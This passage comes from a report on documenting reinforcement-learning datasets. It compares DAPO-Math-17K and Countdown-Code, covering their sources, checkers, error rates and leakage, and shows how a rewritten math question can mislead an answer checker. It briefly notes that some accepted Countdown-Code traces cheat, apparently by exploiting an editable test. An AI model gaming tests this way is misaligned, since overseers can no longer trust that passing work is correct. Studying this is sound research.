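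Most of these fields are the same for thousands of examples, so a developer can store them once and link each example to them. An agent's record would also need the fields needed to replay an episode, and a judge's record would need the rubric and the calibration results. The report of a training run should include other items from Gupta and Joshi's protocol, such as the number of random seeds, the scores of both the best and final models, and a trusted reward measured alongside the training reward.

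### Two open releases

DAPO-Math-17K, the dataset released with *DAPO* in March 2025, has about 17,000 problems, each with an integer answer. It is still in use, for example in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026). Countdown-Code, a newer release, includes the environment and the scripts for generating traces.

| Field | DAPO-Math-17K | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and source | Websites and official competition pages, without a source for each problem | Arithmetic puzzles |
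| Reference | An integer, often after a language model rewrote the question | An exact check of the submitted expression |
| Generator of traces | None, because the dataset has only problems and answers | o4-mini, with summaries of its reasoning |
| Checker | A rule that tests whether two answers are equivalent | An editable test and an exact check |
| Error rates | Not given | The share of accepted traces that cheat, but no false-positive rate |
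| Difficulty | Recalculated during training, but not stored with the problems | No pass rate for each puzzle |
| Leakage | No search for test problems described | Reward-training puzzles kept separate from those used for imitation |

To make answers easy to check, the researchers had a language model rewrite some of the questions in DAPO-Math-17K so that an answer such as $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$ became $a+b+c$. The most serious omission in the dataset's description is that it does not name the model or mention any check of its work.

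A rewritten question can easily become ambiguous. For example, $(1+\sqrt5)/2$ and $(2+\sqrt{20})/4$ are the same number, but the integers in the first add up to 1 + 5 + 2 = 8 and those in the second to 2 + 20 + 4 = 26. Unless the new question asks for the simplest form, the checker could reject a correct solution. It would also accept the wrong expression $(3+\sqrt3)/2$, because 3 + 3 + 2 is also 8. Such cases are hard to find with only the rewritten question and its integer answer, and would be much easier to find if the original question and answer were published too.

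Countdown-Code documents its checker unusually well, because its exact check can identify every cheating trace. But the release statement mentions only the environment and the scripts, not the 15,599 traces or their verdicts. Rerunning the scripts will produce different traces, possibly with a different share of cheating. Other researchers would need the original file, with both verdicts on each trace, to test whether particular traces taught the models to cheat.
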